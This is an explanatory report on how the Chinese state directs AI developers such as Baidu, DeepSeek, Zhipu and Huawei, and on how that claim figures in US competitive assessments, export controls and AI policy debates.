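# Chinese state direction of AI developers, including Baidu and Huawei, as a factor in US competitive assessments

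## What is the claim about Chinese state direction, and which firms does it concern?

State direction of artificial intelligence in China is action by Communist Party or government bodies that changes what an AI firm builds, buys, sells or releases. It includes orders, state shareholdings, public money and rules on what a chatbot may say. American officials, companies and analysts often treat it as an advantage for China because, in their view, Chinese developers have state support and face fewer rules. This view has been part of US debates over research budgets, export controls and AI regulation since about 2017, and people apply it to firms as different as Baidu, a search company, and Huawei, which makes telecoms equipment and chips.

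In a March 2025 letter to the White House science office, OpenAI (2025), the maker of ChatGPT, called the Chinese start-up DeepSeek "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available". It argued that China, as an authoritarian state, can marshal data, energy, talent and money quickly, and that China also gains from the AI laws that individual American states were passing. In the passage on DeepSeek, OpenAI did not say how large the subsidy was or which body exercised the control. It also had a commercial stake, since DeepSeek is a competitor and OpenAI used the same letter to ask for relief from 781 state bills. The Internet Governance Project (2025), an academic group, responded that the accusation was a tiresome trope in its third iteration, after Huawei and TikTok.

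### Three claims in one

The argument conflates three claims. The first is that the state commands the firms, with officials deciding what they build and release and managers complying. The second is that the state funds them through grants, investment, government purchases or cheap electricity. The third is that the state regulates them lightly, so that a Chinese developer faces less regulatory friction than an American one. Regulatory friction is the time, cost and uncertainty that public rules and officials add to building or releasing a model.

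Evidence of state command would come from board seats, vetoes and cases where a firm changed course after an official instruction, and evidence of state money from accounts and shareholder lists. Judging friction requires comparing what a developer must do before release in China and in the United States.

The claim that China commands its AI developers is also in tension with the claim that it regulates them lightly. When a government reviews public chatbots before launch, it is commanding developers and making it harder for them to release products. China has done this since July 2023. According to the timeline in *Artificial Intelligence*, by the Berlin China-research institute MERICS, China was then the first country to adopt final rules on generative AI, and the review amounts to a licensing regime. MERICS also found that state support is heaviest for chipmaking, while developers of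 models and applications get a favourable environment but less direct help. A large figure for semiconductor subsidies is therefore weak evidence about a chatbot company's budget.

OpenAI argued that American state laws are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones. This argument is narrower than the claim that China regulates AI lightly, and it could be true even if Beijing's rules were strict.

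A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Compute is the processing power that developers use to train or run models. An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers set during training, are available for anyone to download and run. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of another model. American companies often attribute Chinese progress to it, but analysts at Brookings, a Washington think tank, judged that distillation improves a model only to a limited extent and does not fully explain what Chinese labs have achieved. The Entity List is the US Commerce Department's list of organisations to which exports need a licence. Huawei has been on it since 2019 and the model developer Zhipu since January 2025.

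### The firms

Nine companies come up most often. In the table, "control" has its company-law meaning, the power to outvote other shareholders or choose the board. It does not cover whether officials can overrule the people who hold that power.

| Firm | What it makes | Listed? | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | Search engine, ERNIE models, self-driving cars | New York and Hong Kong | Founder Robin Li, through high-vote shares |
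| Huawei | Telecoms equipment, phones, cloud services, Ascend AI chips | No | A body that holds shares on employees' behalf; outsiders dispute what this means |
| Alibaba | Online retail, cloud services, Qwen models | New York and Hong Kong | A partnership of senior managers, which nominates most directors |
| Tencent | WeChat, games, Hunyuan models | Hong Kong | No majority holder; the founder's management team runs it |
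| ByteDance | Douyin (the Chinese TikTok), Doubao chatbot | No | Founder Zhang Yiming |
| DeepSeek | Open-weight DeepSeek models | No | Founder Liang Wenfeng |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | GLM models | Hong Kong | Founding team from Tsinghua University |
| Moonshot | Kimi models | No | Founders, led by Yang Zhilin |
| MiniMax | Text, speech and video models | Hong Kong | Founder Yan Junjie |

These firms are less separate than the rows suggest. Alibaba has invested in Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax, all of which compete with its own Qwen. The field is also crowded. In *China's AI Policies*, a draft survey with data to mid-2026, Jernite, Chen and colleagues counted 15 organisations in China and 4 in the United States that had published an original open-weight model of at least 250 billion parameters since the start of 2025. The count leaves out American developers that keep their weights private. The researchers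 interpret the crowding as a goal of Chinese policy, since regulators try to keep several viable competitors in the market. If that is right, state direction in this sector differs from a government backing one champion.

Baidu became a standard example for American readers because it was on a short official list of Chinese AI companies. In 2017, China's science ministry named Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and the voice-recognition company iFlytek as the first members of a "national team" for AI, as Meng and Dai reported in *China recruits Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent to AI ‘national team’*. Fortune (2021) listed the field each company was to lead: autonomous driving for Baidu, smart cities for Alibaba, medical imaging for Tencent and voice for iFlytek.

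Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018. Briefing slides among the records that EPIC (2020), a privacy group, obtained from the commission present Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent as "The Big 3". The slides value Baidu at $78 billion, far below Alibaba at $470 billion and Tencent at $504 billion. Baidu regained some prominence in March 2023 when it announced ERNIE Bot, which observers widely saw as a Chinese response to ChatGPT.

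Huawei entered the argument because of its telecoms business. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), a history for the Carnegie Endowment, describes how the progress of Huawei and its rival ZTE in 5G networks convinced Chinese leaders that industrial policy worked, and how they then took a similar approach to AI. American officials had by then treated Huawei as a security risk for years, so it was a ready comparison for any later Chinese company. OpenAI compared DeepSeek to Huawei twice in its letter.

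Neither Baidu nor Huawei makes the leading Chinese models today. In November 2026, three models tied for first among domestic ones on SuperCLUE, a Chinese-language benchmark that treats scores within one point as a tie: Alibaba's Qwen4-Max with 61.61 points, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro with 61.46 and Tencent's Hy4 with 61.01, according to 快科技's *千问、腾讯混元与Kimi并列第一，中文大模型最新榜单公布* (2026). On Arena, an international site where users vote blind on models' answers, the highest-ranked Chinese model in the week of 16 to 22 November was Moonshot's Kimi K3, in 22nd place. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max was 26th and Zhipu's GLM 5.3 was 30th, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). These votes measure user preference, which is only loosely related to capability.

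Different firms stand out on other measures. ByteDance's Doubao leads among Chinese consumers, with 168 million monthly users according to MERICS. Abroad, Chinese models attract users mainly through their low prices. Fortune (2026) reported in July that a million tokens of output, about 750,000 words, cost $50 from Anthropic's Fable model, $15 from Kimi K3, $4.40 from Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and about $0.87 from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The American coding company Cursor built one of its own models on Kimi.

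Alibaba and Tencent were on the ministry's first list in 2017 and still lead, so the officials did not choose badly. But DeepSeek and Moonshot did not exist then, and analysts would need new evidence to extend 2019 findings about Baidu or Huawei to them.

### The Chinese agencies

Writers on the subject often use "party-state" to mean the Communist Party and the government bodies it leads, taken as one system. Six of those government bodies matter most for AI.

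- The State Council, China's cabinet, sets national policy, including the 2017 AI plan and the "AI Plus" strategy of August 2025 for spreading AI through the economy.
- The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates online content and reviews public chatbots before launch.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees manufacturing and telecoms and coordinates the testing and rollout of AI products.
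- The Ministry of Science and Technology supports research, and it led the work of carrying out the 2017 plan.
- The Ministry of Commerce handles trade and foreign investment, including China's own export controls.
- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning commission, draws up economic plans and weighs new rules against their cost to growth.

These bodies compete. According to Singer and Sheehan, the science ministry dominated AI policy until about 2020, the Cyberspace Administration then overtook it, and the NDRC gained ground after 2022. Officials in Beijing watch the order in which agencies sign a regulation because it signals rank and affects budgets and careers. The NDRC signed the 2023 rules for generative AI second, after the Cyberspace Administration. A company may therefore face one agency that wants it to grow and another that wants to check its models'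 answers, and "the state" in the American claim can mean either.

### Competitive assessments

A competitive assessment is an official or private judgement of how US and Chinese AI compare and why. State direction is one of the explanations offered. Congress has set up bodies to provide such assessments, including the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. Its *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) states that the United States led in AI models but that China was pursuing "numerous government-led and ostensibly private efforts". The commission's use of "ostensibly" implies that the state directs nominally private efforts, but the commission does not argue for that claim.

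Congress also hears from outside experts. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan wrote that China's top models were several months or more behind the American frontier and that Chinese labs, especially start-ups, were short of both compute and capital. The shortage of capital is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the claim that state funding supports these firms. Think tanks and companies also write assessments, often on request. When the White House asked for comments on its AI Action Plan in early 2025, respondents included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, trade groups and several research institutes, according to Just Security.

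The decisions at stake include which chips American firms may sell to China, whether public bodies may use Chinese models, how much Washington spends on research and how far it lets the states regulate AI. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) said that federal AI funding should not go to states with burdensome AI rules. OpenAI had asked for a stronger measure, a federal override of such laws, and had used competition with China as a main argument.

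### From the 2017 plan to DeepSeek's R1

The claim took its modern form in 2017. That July, the State Council published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. Chinese start-ups were already attracting investment. According to figures cited by Singer and Sheehan, they received 48% of the world's equity investment in AI start-ups that year, up from 11% in 2016 and ahead of the American share of 38%. Much of that money came from private and foreign investors. In November, Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, predicted that China would catch up by 2020, be better than the United States by 2025 and dominate the industry by 2030, as quoted in *Innovation Ecosystems Theory Revisited* (Arenal, Armuña and colleagues, 2025). American models still lead, although 2025 has passed.

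Schmidt went on to chair the NSCAI, which delivered its final report in March 2021. In the NSCAI's *Chair and Vice Chair Letter*, he and his deputy called China "an AI peer in many areas" and a leader in some applications. The full commission thought China had a reasonable chance of overtaking the United States within a decade. It partly credited state planning, writing in *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation* that China had moved faster and with more determination, guided by a set of plans for ministries, universities and companies. The commission rejected a state-directed economy for the United States but wanted a stronger government role, with a technology council in the White House and, as Defense One (2021) reported, federal spending on AI research of $32 billion a year by 2026. Four years later, OpenAI drew different policy conclusions from much the same picture of China, asking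 mainly for fewer rules, along with infrastructure and export policies to help American firms.

The commission's timing was also awkward, because it was writing about Chinese determination while Chinese regulators were cracking down on their own technology companies. Regulators stopped Alibaba's financial affiliate, Ant Group, from going public, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion, and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi just after it listed in New York. Singer and Sheehan see a cycle in which Chinese leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and loosen it to help growth when they feel weak. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made them feel weak, since it showed that China had fallen behind despite years of heavy investment. The Cyberspace Administration then softened its draft rules on generative AI after researchers and companies, including Baidu, objected.

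In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that rivalled OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tasks. Shares in Nvidia, the American company whose chips most AI developers use, fell nearly 17% in a day. OpenAI sent its letter to the White House seven weeks later.

DeepSeek was an odd choice as proof of state backing. Liang Wenfeng launched it in 2023 with money from his own hedge fund, High-Flyer (Griessel, 2026, *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?*). It closed its first outside funding round only in June 2026, and Liang put in about 20 billion of the roughly 50 billion yuan (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*). Tax relief or local grants may have helped it earlier, but state investors supplied only 2% of that first round and about 27% of a second one in October 2026, according to figures from The Information relayed by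 智东西 in *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026). In Singer and Sheehan's reading, R1 seems to have surprised China's leaders, and the invitations to high-level Party meetings came after its release.

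## How does the state direct Baidu, DeepSeek and other model developers?

The Chinese state leaves the ownership and daily running of most model developers to private managers, but it steers the companies through plans, titles, small shareholdings, Party units, regulation and occasional outright bans. *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* (DiPippo, Sine and Lenain, 2026), a study for the US research organisation RAND, sorts Chinese industrial policy into five channels and 18 instruments. Many of these instruments matter more to battery makers than to chatbot companies, but the scheme helps to distinguish command from support.

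| Channel | Instruments | What a model developer meets |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal | Direct subsidies, tax breaks, research support, government procurement, talent programmes | Money and customers, if its work fits official priorities |
| Financial | Government equity, credit, capital markets | State funds as shareholders, easier stock-market listings |
| Real economy | Below-market inputs, industrial parks, trade and foreign investment measures | Cheap power and land, limits on foreign deals |
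| Party-firm relations | Advantages for state-owned enterprises, Party embedding and regulatory steering, "harnessing and reassurance" of private firms | Party units, special management shares, antitrust and data cases, champion titles |
| Overseas | Belt and Road projects, overseas finance, overseas industrial parks, technical standards | Help in foreign markets |

Command appears mainly in the row on Party-firm relations. DiPippo and colleagues found a division of labour behind it, in which the leadership reserves capital-heavy and security-sensitive sectors such as energy and telecoms for state-owned enterprises and leaves AI, electric vehicles, biotechnology and drones to private firms. It disciplines some private firms, promotes others and promises all of them fair treatment. The researchers judge that coordination is strongest when leaders set an agenda and mobilise people behind it,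 and weaker when officials have to carry it out.

### National plans and the national AI team

National plans are the state's broadest instrument and the least binding on a company. In the 2017 plan, the State Council set targets for the size of China's core AI industry: more than 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. In its 2025 "AI Plus" strategy, it called for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to pass 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. In the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, the state promises "extraordinary measures" on core technologies such as chips.

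These plans instruct ministries and provincial governments. A private developer that ignores them breaks no law, but it may miss out on the credit, equity, tax relief and contracts that officials direct towards priority fields. DiPippo and colleagues point out that firms therefore have a reason to signal that their work fits the plans. Outsiders then find it hard to judge a plan's effect, because a company that adopts the language of AI Plus may have changed its product or only how it describes the product.

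American officials sometimes read more into the plans. In November 2026 two House committees published the results of a seven-month inquiry, announced in the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). The report, on the House Committee on Homeland Security's website, describes the release of open-weight models as a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. The committees' Republican chairmen cite a State Council instruction to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". But Alibaba and DeepSeek began publishing model weights in 2023, two years before AI Plus, so that initiative cannot have prompted their choice, though it may have made the choice harder to reverse.

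The science ministry gives some firms National AI team status. Each is supposed to run a platform in its assigned field that smaller companies and researchers can use. A firm that neglects this duty risks losing the title and some official goodwill, but not its right to operate. The title also became less exclusive as the ministry gave it to more firms. By August 2019 there were 15, including SenseTime, a computer-vision company, and Huawei, whose field was basic software and hardware.

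### Party units and special management shares

The Communist Party also has a presence inside private companies. China's Company Law provides for Party units in firms and requires companies to give them the "necessary conditions" for their work. The Party's charter calls for a unit wherever three or more Party members work. In a private firm, the unit's formal task is to promote Party policy and see that the company obeys the law, whereas in a state-owned enterprise the Party secretary usually also chairs the board. According to a survey that DiPippo and colleagues cite, half of China's private firms had a Party unit by 2018, up sharply from 2012.

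That count of Party units is weak evidence that the Party directs the firm, because a unit might vet product launches or only organise study sessions. The units do give officials a source of information inside the firm and a group of employees who are also loyal to the Party, which could matter in a dispute. Showing that they direct AI development would require a case in which a Party committee overruled managers about a model.

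A special management share is a stake, typically about 1%, that gives a state body a board seat or a veto. In April 2021 a company owned by three state bodies, one of them a fund linked to the Cyberspace Administration, bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors. The Financial Times reported in January 2023 that a similar investor had taken 1% of an Alibaba media subsidiary. A firm can in principle refuse to sell, but these subsidiaries depend on licences from the same authorities that want the stake.

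ByteDance has said the arrangement concerns its Chinese content licences and has no effect on its business abroad. The structure partly supports this, since the stake is in a subsidiary and carries no vote in the parent company. However, a state-appointed director can see plans early and object to them before they become public, and outsiders cannot know how often that happens. Both known stakes are in businesses that distribute news and video, which suggests officials wanted influence over content more than over AI research.

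### The intelligence law, summonses and travel limits

The National Intelligence Law of 2017 is the instrument American officials cite most often. Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work, and Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to request that help. Anyone who obstructs the work can be detained for up to 15 days, or prosecuted in serious cases. A developer asked for user data or for help with a cyber operation would have little room to refuse and could not realistically appeal to an independent court.

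The law supports a warning about what a Chinese firm could be made to do with data it holds, but not a claim about how competitive the firm is. It covers intelligence work, so it gives officials no power to decide which model Baidu trains next or what DeepSeek charges. It also requires people to keep secret what they learn about intelligence work, so the lack of public cases involving AI developers probably does not indicate how often agencies use the law.

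Most pressure on technology companies is less formal. A regulator calls executives to a meeting, known in Chinese as *yuetan*, tells them what is wrong and expects them to correct it. Four financial regulators summoned Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, in November 2020 after he had criticised them in a speech, and Ant's stock-market listing collapsed the next day. According to DiPippo and colleagues, regulators then made Ant restructure as a financial holding company, fined the delivery firm Meituan 3.4 billion yuan and Didi 8 billion, and stopped Tencent from merging two game-streaming sites. They accept that some of these interventions dealt with real market problems, but conclude that the interventions also reduced the firms' autonomy.

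Those cases matter to model developers even though none was about a language model. Several of the companies involved also develop models, and executives saw how quickly a regulator could act. The content rules that a chatbot must satisfy before launch are a more routine form of pressure.

Travel limits are the least documented instrument. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. The following month, The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and the authorities have published no rule or penalty. If the reports are right, the limits make it harder for American companies to hire these researchers. They also reduce Chinese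 firms' contact with foreign colleagues and customers, and could discourage researchers from returning to China.

### How Beijing undid Meta's purchase of Manus

The clearest recent case of the state commanding a developer involves Manus, an AI agent that browses the web, writes reports and does other tasks for users. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, started in China in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. According to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026), the company raised $75 million in 2025 in a round led by the American investor Benchmark. It then closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff and moved to Singapore, which helped it get around US limits on investment in Chinese AI.

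Meta bought Manus on 29 December 2025 for more than $2 billion. Chinese authorities opened an investigation soon afterwards, although the seller was by then a Singapore company and the buyer American. In spring 2026 China's planning commission, the NDRC, ordered Meta to unwind the purchase on national security grounds. Meta had maintained that the deal complied with the law (*Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026). The Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES reported that by June Meta had nevertheless cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus (Lee, *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*, 2026).

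Manus told its users on 11 August that it would become independent again. It said it would delete data that some users had generated since the day Meta bought the company, and gave them until 23 August to make copies. *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) noted that Manus attributed the deletion to regulatory requirements "in specific parts of the world" without naming them. By September the founders Xiao Hong, Zhang Tao and Ji Yichao were back in control. The shareholder structure was still unsettled, and there was talk of Tencent becoming the largest shareholder, according to China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026).

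Chinese authorities ordered Manus's sale to Meta undone even though the company had moved to Singapore and the sale was complete. Even *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, called this a rare unwinding of a high-profile technology deal. The order kept the team and its technology out of an American company, which is a gain for China if the team does equally good work on its own. But Manus's founders and investors lost a sale at four times the company's earlier value of $500 million. Other Chinese founders now have a reason to leave earlier, before they build anything in China that the authorities would want to protect, and foreign investors have a reason to pay less for the companies of founders who stay.

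### Baidu after its 2017 assignment

Baidu is a useful test of state direction because it had official favour early and has a long public record. It is a Cayman Islands company with shares listed on Nasdaq and in Hong Kong. According to its *Annual Report 2023*, Class B shares carry ten votes each and Class A shares carry one. At the end of 2025 Baidu reported about 524 million Class B and 2,198 million Class A shares, so Class B made up 19% of the shares and carried 70% of the votes. Most Class B shares belong to Robin Li, the chairman and chief executive, and no outside shareholder, state or private, can outvote him.

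Officials can still influence Baidu because it depends on their permission. China restricts foreign ownership of internet businesses, so mainland companies that Baidu controls by contract hold the licences for its website. Beijing has tolerated this arrangement for two decades without fully endorsing it in law. Baidu's self-driving cars also need permits from each city where they operate.

Baidu had been developing autonomous driving for several years when it launched Apollo, its open driving platform, in April 2017. Seven months later, the science ministry named Baidu to the national AI team, recognising a company that already led the field. Baidu still faced obstacles despite official favour. Traffic police opened an investigation that July when Li rode in a self-driving car on a Beijing ring road to promote Apollo.

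After the assignment, Beijing gave Baidu its first licences for road tests in the city in March 2018, and in August 2022 Wuhan and Chongqing allowed it to charge for rides in cars with nobody at the wheel. The title may have reassured the local officials who had to sign such permits. Yet Pony.ai, a start-up without the title, obtained a taxi licence for its self-driving cars in Guangzhou in April 2022. Pony.ai and WeRide, another start-up outside the national team, both run robotaxis today and listed on Nasdaq in 2024. Baidu's Apollo Go remains one of the largest such services, and Baidu told its investors that the magazine Fast Company recognised it in 2026 alongside the American company Waymo. The title may have helped Baidu remain one of the leading robotaxi operators, but it did not prevent other companies from entering the market.

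Baidu lost its early lead in language models. Ernie Bot came out months before most domestic rivals, and Baidu claimed more than 100 million users for it by the end of 2023. Fortune (2025) reported that by early 2025 Baidu was competing against an array of Chinese technology companies. DeepSeek's success then changed Baidu's policy, which no known official order had done. Li had long argued for keeping Baidu's best models closed. In February 2025, weeks after DeepSeek released R1, Baidu said it would make Ernie Bot free and publish the weights of its next model.

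Baidu said that ERNIE 5.1, released in May 2026, ranked first among Chinese models on Arena's text leaderboard. By November, however, other firms led the domestic rankings. Baidu had meanwhile reorganised its research under a new committee of young specialists. CnTechPost's *Baidu steps up AI offensive with new model committee* presents this as the company's own attempt to turn models into products faster.

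Investors take a harsher view of Baidu, whose shares were worth about $40 billion at the price on 8 June 2026, roughly half the $78 billion in the NSCAI's briefing slides. Much of that decline reflects its search advertising business, so it is only a rough guide to how Baidu's AI is doing. Still, Baidu has not pulled ahead since 2019, despite being the state's chosen firm. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek attended Xi Jinping's meeting with private entrepreneurs in February 2025. Observers could not find Baidu's Robin Li in the television footage, and Baidu's shares fell.

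### DeepSeek and Zhipu

DeepSeek and Zhipu both publish strong open-weight models, but their relations with the state began differently. DeepSeek was funded by a hedge fund, without state investors or a national title, and officials paid close attention to it only after it released R1. Since then, it has had a meeting with Xi, reportedly faced travel limits, come under pressure to use domestic chips and, in 2026, received state money. The state provided 27% of the new investment in the October funding round, so its stake in the company is much smaller than 27%, and Liang remains in control.

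Zhipu, a Beijing company that grew out of a Tsinghua University laboratory in 2019, has taken public money. In March 2025 alone, investment companies owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu bought stakes in it. Such state shareholders can ask for information, jobs and a local office. But the three cities have different local interests, so they are unlikely to give Zhipu a single set of orders, and its founders still run the company.

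The House chairmen wrote that Chinese developers increasingly "answer to Beijing", and pointed to state funds and state-owned shareholders that help them bear heavy losses. The claim about state financial support is well founded for Zhipu. It described DeepSeek poorly until 2026 but fits better now. The shareholdings alone do not show who chooses the research at either company. DeepSeek released R1 before it had state shareholders, which suggests that state ownership was not necessary to reach the front rank in China.

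### What is documented about military ties?

Some American officials go further and say that these firms work for the Chinese military. The best-known accusation against Baidu dates from January 2024, when the South China Morning Post reported a "physical link" between the company and the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, though the newspaper later removed the wording (TechNode, 2024). The report concerned a December 2023 paper in which researchers at the PLA's Information Engineering University described an experiment with two public chatbots, Baidu's Ernie Bot and iFlytek's Spark. They gave Ernie Bot information about a combat situation and had it generate manoeuvres and predict how an opponent would respond.

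Baidu's Hong Kong shares fell more than 11.5% on the next trading day, Newsday reported. The company told the state newspaper Global Times that it had not done business with the researchers or their institutions or provided them with a tailored service, and that anyone could use Ernie Bot. The paper is consistent with this denial, since the researchers used functions open to the public. Richard Windsor, a technology analyst quoted by Mobile World Live, called the link "tenuous at best". The experiment shows that military researchers were interested in commercial chatbots, but it is not evidence that Baidu helped them.

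In June 2026 the Pentagon nevertheless added Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies, known as the 1260H list after a section of US law. Baidu (2026) responded that it was not a military company, that it did not contribute to "military-civil fusion", the Chinese policy of drawing private firms into defence work, and that the listing would not hurt its business. The Pentagon added 65 names in total, including Alibaba, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Tencent had been on the list since 2025. The House Select Committee on China (2025) had welcomed reports that the Pentagon's deputy secretary wanted Baidu added.

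Being on the Pentagon's list is weak evidence of what a particular firm has done. Beijing's fusion policy is so broad that the Pentagon could in theory justify listing almost any Chinese company with a US presence, according to O'Keeffe (2026), in *Pentagon accuses Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, three of China’s biggest companies*. Trade and diplomacy evidently also affected who was on the list. O'Keeffe reports that the Pentagon posted a version in February and withdrew it within minutes, after White House officials objected that it left out two memory-chip makers. The officials feared that removing these firms would look like a concession and would hurt American and South Korean competitors.

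The House report of November 2026 contains more specific material. Its authors collected notices in which the Chinese military set out what it wanted to buy. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes several:

- In October 2024 a military buyer wanted Zhipu's GLM models on an office network.
- In January 2026 another sought servers for a command system that could run both Qwen and DeepSeek.
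- In May 2026 a buyer asked for comments on a project that named DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models, all of which had to work without internet access.
- On 10 July 2026 a notice specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, a network on which personnel practise attacks.

These records are good evidence of demand, but they are not contracts with the developers, and the committees pointed to no real operation in which Chinese forces had relied on DeepSeek. A military supplier, like any other user, can install an open-weight model without asking the company that made it, so military use of Qwen does not by itself tie Alibaba to the PLA. Airbnb, for example, told the committees that it ran customised Qwen models on American servers for customer support, and both Airbnb and DoorDash said that they had never paid a Chinese developer or signed an agreement with one.

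According to IANS, the committees reported in the annex on Zhipu that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA Cyberspace Force had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees understand the bureau to handle signals intelligence and cyber espionage. They inferred from the visits, with "moderate confidence", that Zhipu and the bureau had a line of communication, but did not report what the two discussed. The visits could have concerned a sale, a security inspection or joint work on hacking tools, and these would have very different implications.

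Seyfferth (2026), reporting on a Bloomberg investigation for the German site Dr. Web, wrote that four Zhipu founders had worked on a research project partly funded by an institute that MI5, Britain's domestic security service, considers close to Chinese intelligence. Together with the visits, this makes a relationship between Zhipu and the security services more plausible than one between Baidu and those services. The public evidence is still limited to the funding link and an inference from the visits, and includes no contract, product or transfer of technology.

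### How tight is the control?

Several analysts think Americans overestimate how much the Chinese state coordinates AI developers. Lin (2026) argues in *Forged in a Knife Fight* that market forces have driven China's progress in AI as much as state direction has. China has about 5,100 AI firms, which compete on price and for staff and local backing. ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99% in May 2024, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. DeepSeek announced in May 2026 that a 75% price cut on its V4-Pro model would be permanent. ByteDance and Tencent have recruited researchers from their rivals with offers worth millions.

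Chinese commentators call the competition among the country's AI developers *neijuan*, or involution, meaning that it grows more intense while everyone's returns shrink. A planner with full control would be unlikely to design it, because it wastes money on duplicate models and drives out smaller companies. It has also given Chinese users and developers very cheap AI and forced firms such as Baidu to abandon strategies that were not working. Low prices and open weights, the behaviour Americans find most threatening, are what one would expect from companies desperate for users.

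Local governments add to the rivalry. Lin writes that more than thirty provincial-level governments are backing AI firms of their own choice, and some finance companies based in other provinces, as Zhipu's investors did. Anhui province cited competition with other regions as the reason for its AI plan. Local officials do this because visible economic growth still improves their chances of promotion the most, and because local planning offices answer to local leaders and only indirectly to Beijing. Xi complained about the result in July 2025, asking whether every province should be developing AI, computing power and electric vehicles.

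Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, describes a system between command and free competition, which she calls "managed pluralism". She draws the idea from an official slogan that the government builds the stage and enterprises put on the show. The state provides power stations, data centres and trained engineers, protects domestic chipmakers and decides which subjects are off limits. Companies compete within those limits, and officials do not choose the winner in advance. This description fits the model developers' record better than a chain of command does. It also explains why DeepSeek could surprise the leadership while depending on Chinese universities and electricity that public policy had helped to supply.

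Those who see tight control reply that the state need not give daily orders if it can intervene whenever it wants, and that managers who remember Ant and Manus will avoid a confrontation without being asked. On this view, fierce competition in ordinary times doesn't show what would happen in a crisis, when Beijing might demand a firm's data, its engineers or an end to open releases. Lin himself accepts that the state has the legal means to compel its companies. Managers' self-restraint also leaves no trace, so this theory predicts a lack of recorded orders.

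The argument that the state can compel even independent companies is more persuasive about security than about competitiveness. An American hospital or ministry that sends sensitive data to a Chinese company has to consider what the company could be forced to do, however independent it is today. But while officials can block a sale, remove an app or keep an engineer at home, these powers don't produce better models, and frequent use of them frightens investors and founders. Beijing appears to recognise this. After the crackdown on technology companies, it published 31 measures to support private business in 2023, set up an NDRC bureau for the private economy, and passed a law in 2025 that promises private firms equal treatment.

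The state can also control one firm more easily than the whole field. The NDRC could reverse the sale of Manus because it had only one deal to undo. Xi has not been able to stop the provinces from all funding AI at once, because the local officials who would have to carry out that instruction benefit in their careers from ignoring it.

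## How is Huawei tied to the state, and what happens when developers are pressed to use its chips?

Huawei is more closely tied to Chinese industrial policy than any of the model developers, because it designs the Ascend chips that Beijing wants them to use instead of Nvidia's. No public evidence shows that the state owns Huawei, but the state has helped to finance it, and officials have discouraged Chinese firms from buying Nvidia's chips. This pressure has probably hindered developers such as DeepSeek more than any other form of state direction so far. They can now run their models on Ascend at large scale, but training new ones on it is still slow and difficult.

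### Ownership through a trade union committee

A holding company owns all of Huawei's operating company. In 2018, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, held about 1.14% of the holding company and a body called a trade union committee held the rest, according to The China Project's *Who owns Huawei?*. In its annual report for that year, Huawei called itself "a private company wholly owned by its employees" and reported 96,768 employee shareholders.

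Balding and Clarke (2019), in *Who Owns Huawei?*, disputed this description. They argued that the committee is the legal owner and that Huawei's employees have only a contractual right to share in the profits, whereas ordinary shareholders can vote, sell their shares and claim part of the company's assets. The All-China Federation of Trade Unions, which the Communist Party leads, supervises all official unions in China. Balding and Clarke concluded that if the committee's stake is genuine and the committee works as Chinese unions generally do, Huawei "may be deemed effectively state-owned".

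Huawei called a press conference to rebut the paper, Li Tao reported in the South China Morning Post. Jiang Xisheng, the board's chief secretary, accepted part of the argument. He said employees are not registered as shareholders and "that's why we call the shares virtual shares", according to a transcript quoted in evidence to the UK Parliament. Huawei argued that the union is only a legal vehicle. Chinese law limits this type of company to 50 shareholders, so tens of thousands of employees could not register individually. Employees with virtual shares elect a commission of representatives, which elects the board. Clarke later acknowledged that his point about state ownership was hypothetical and assumed that the union used its control rights independently.

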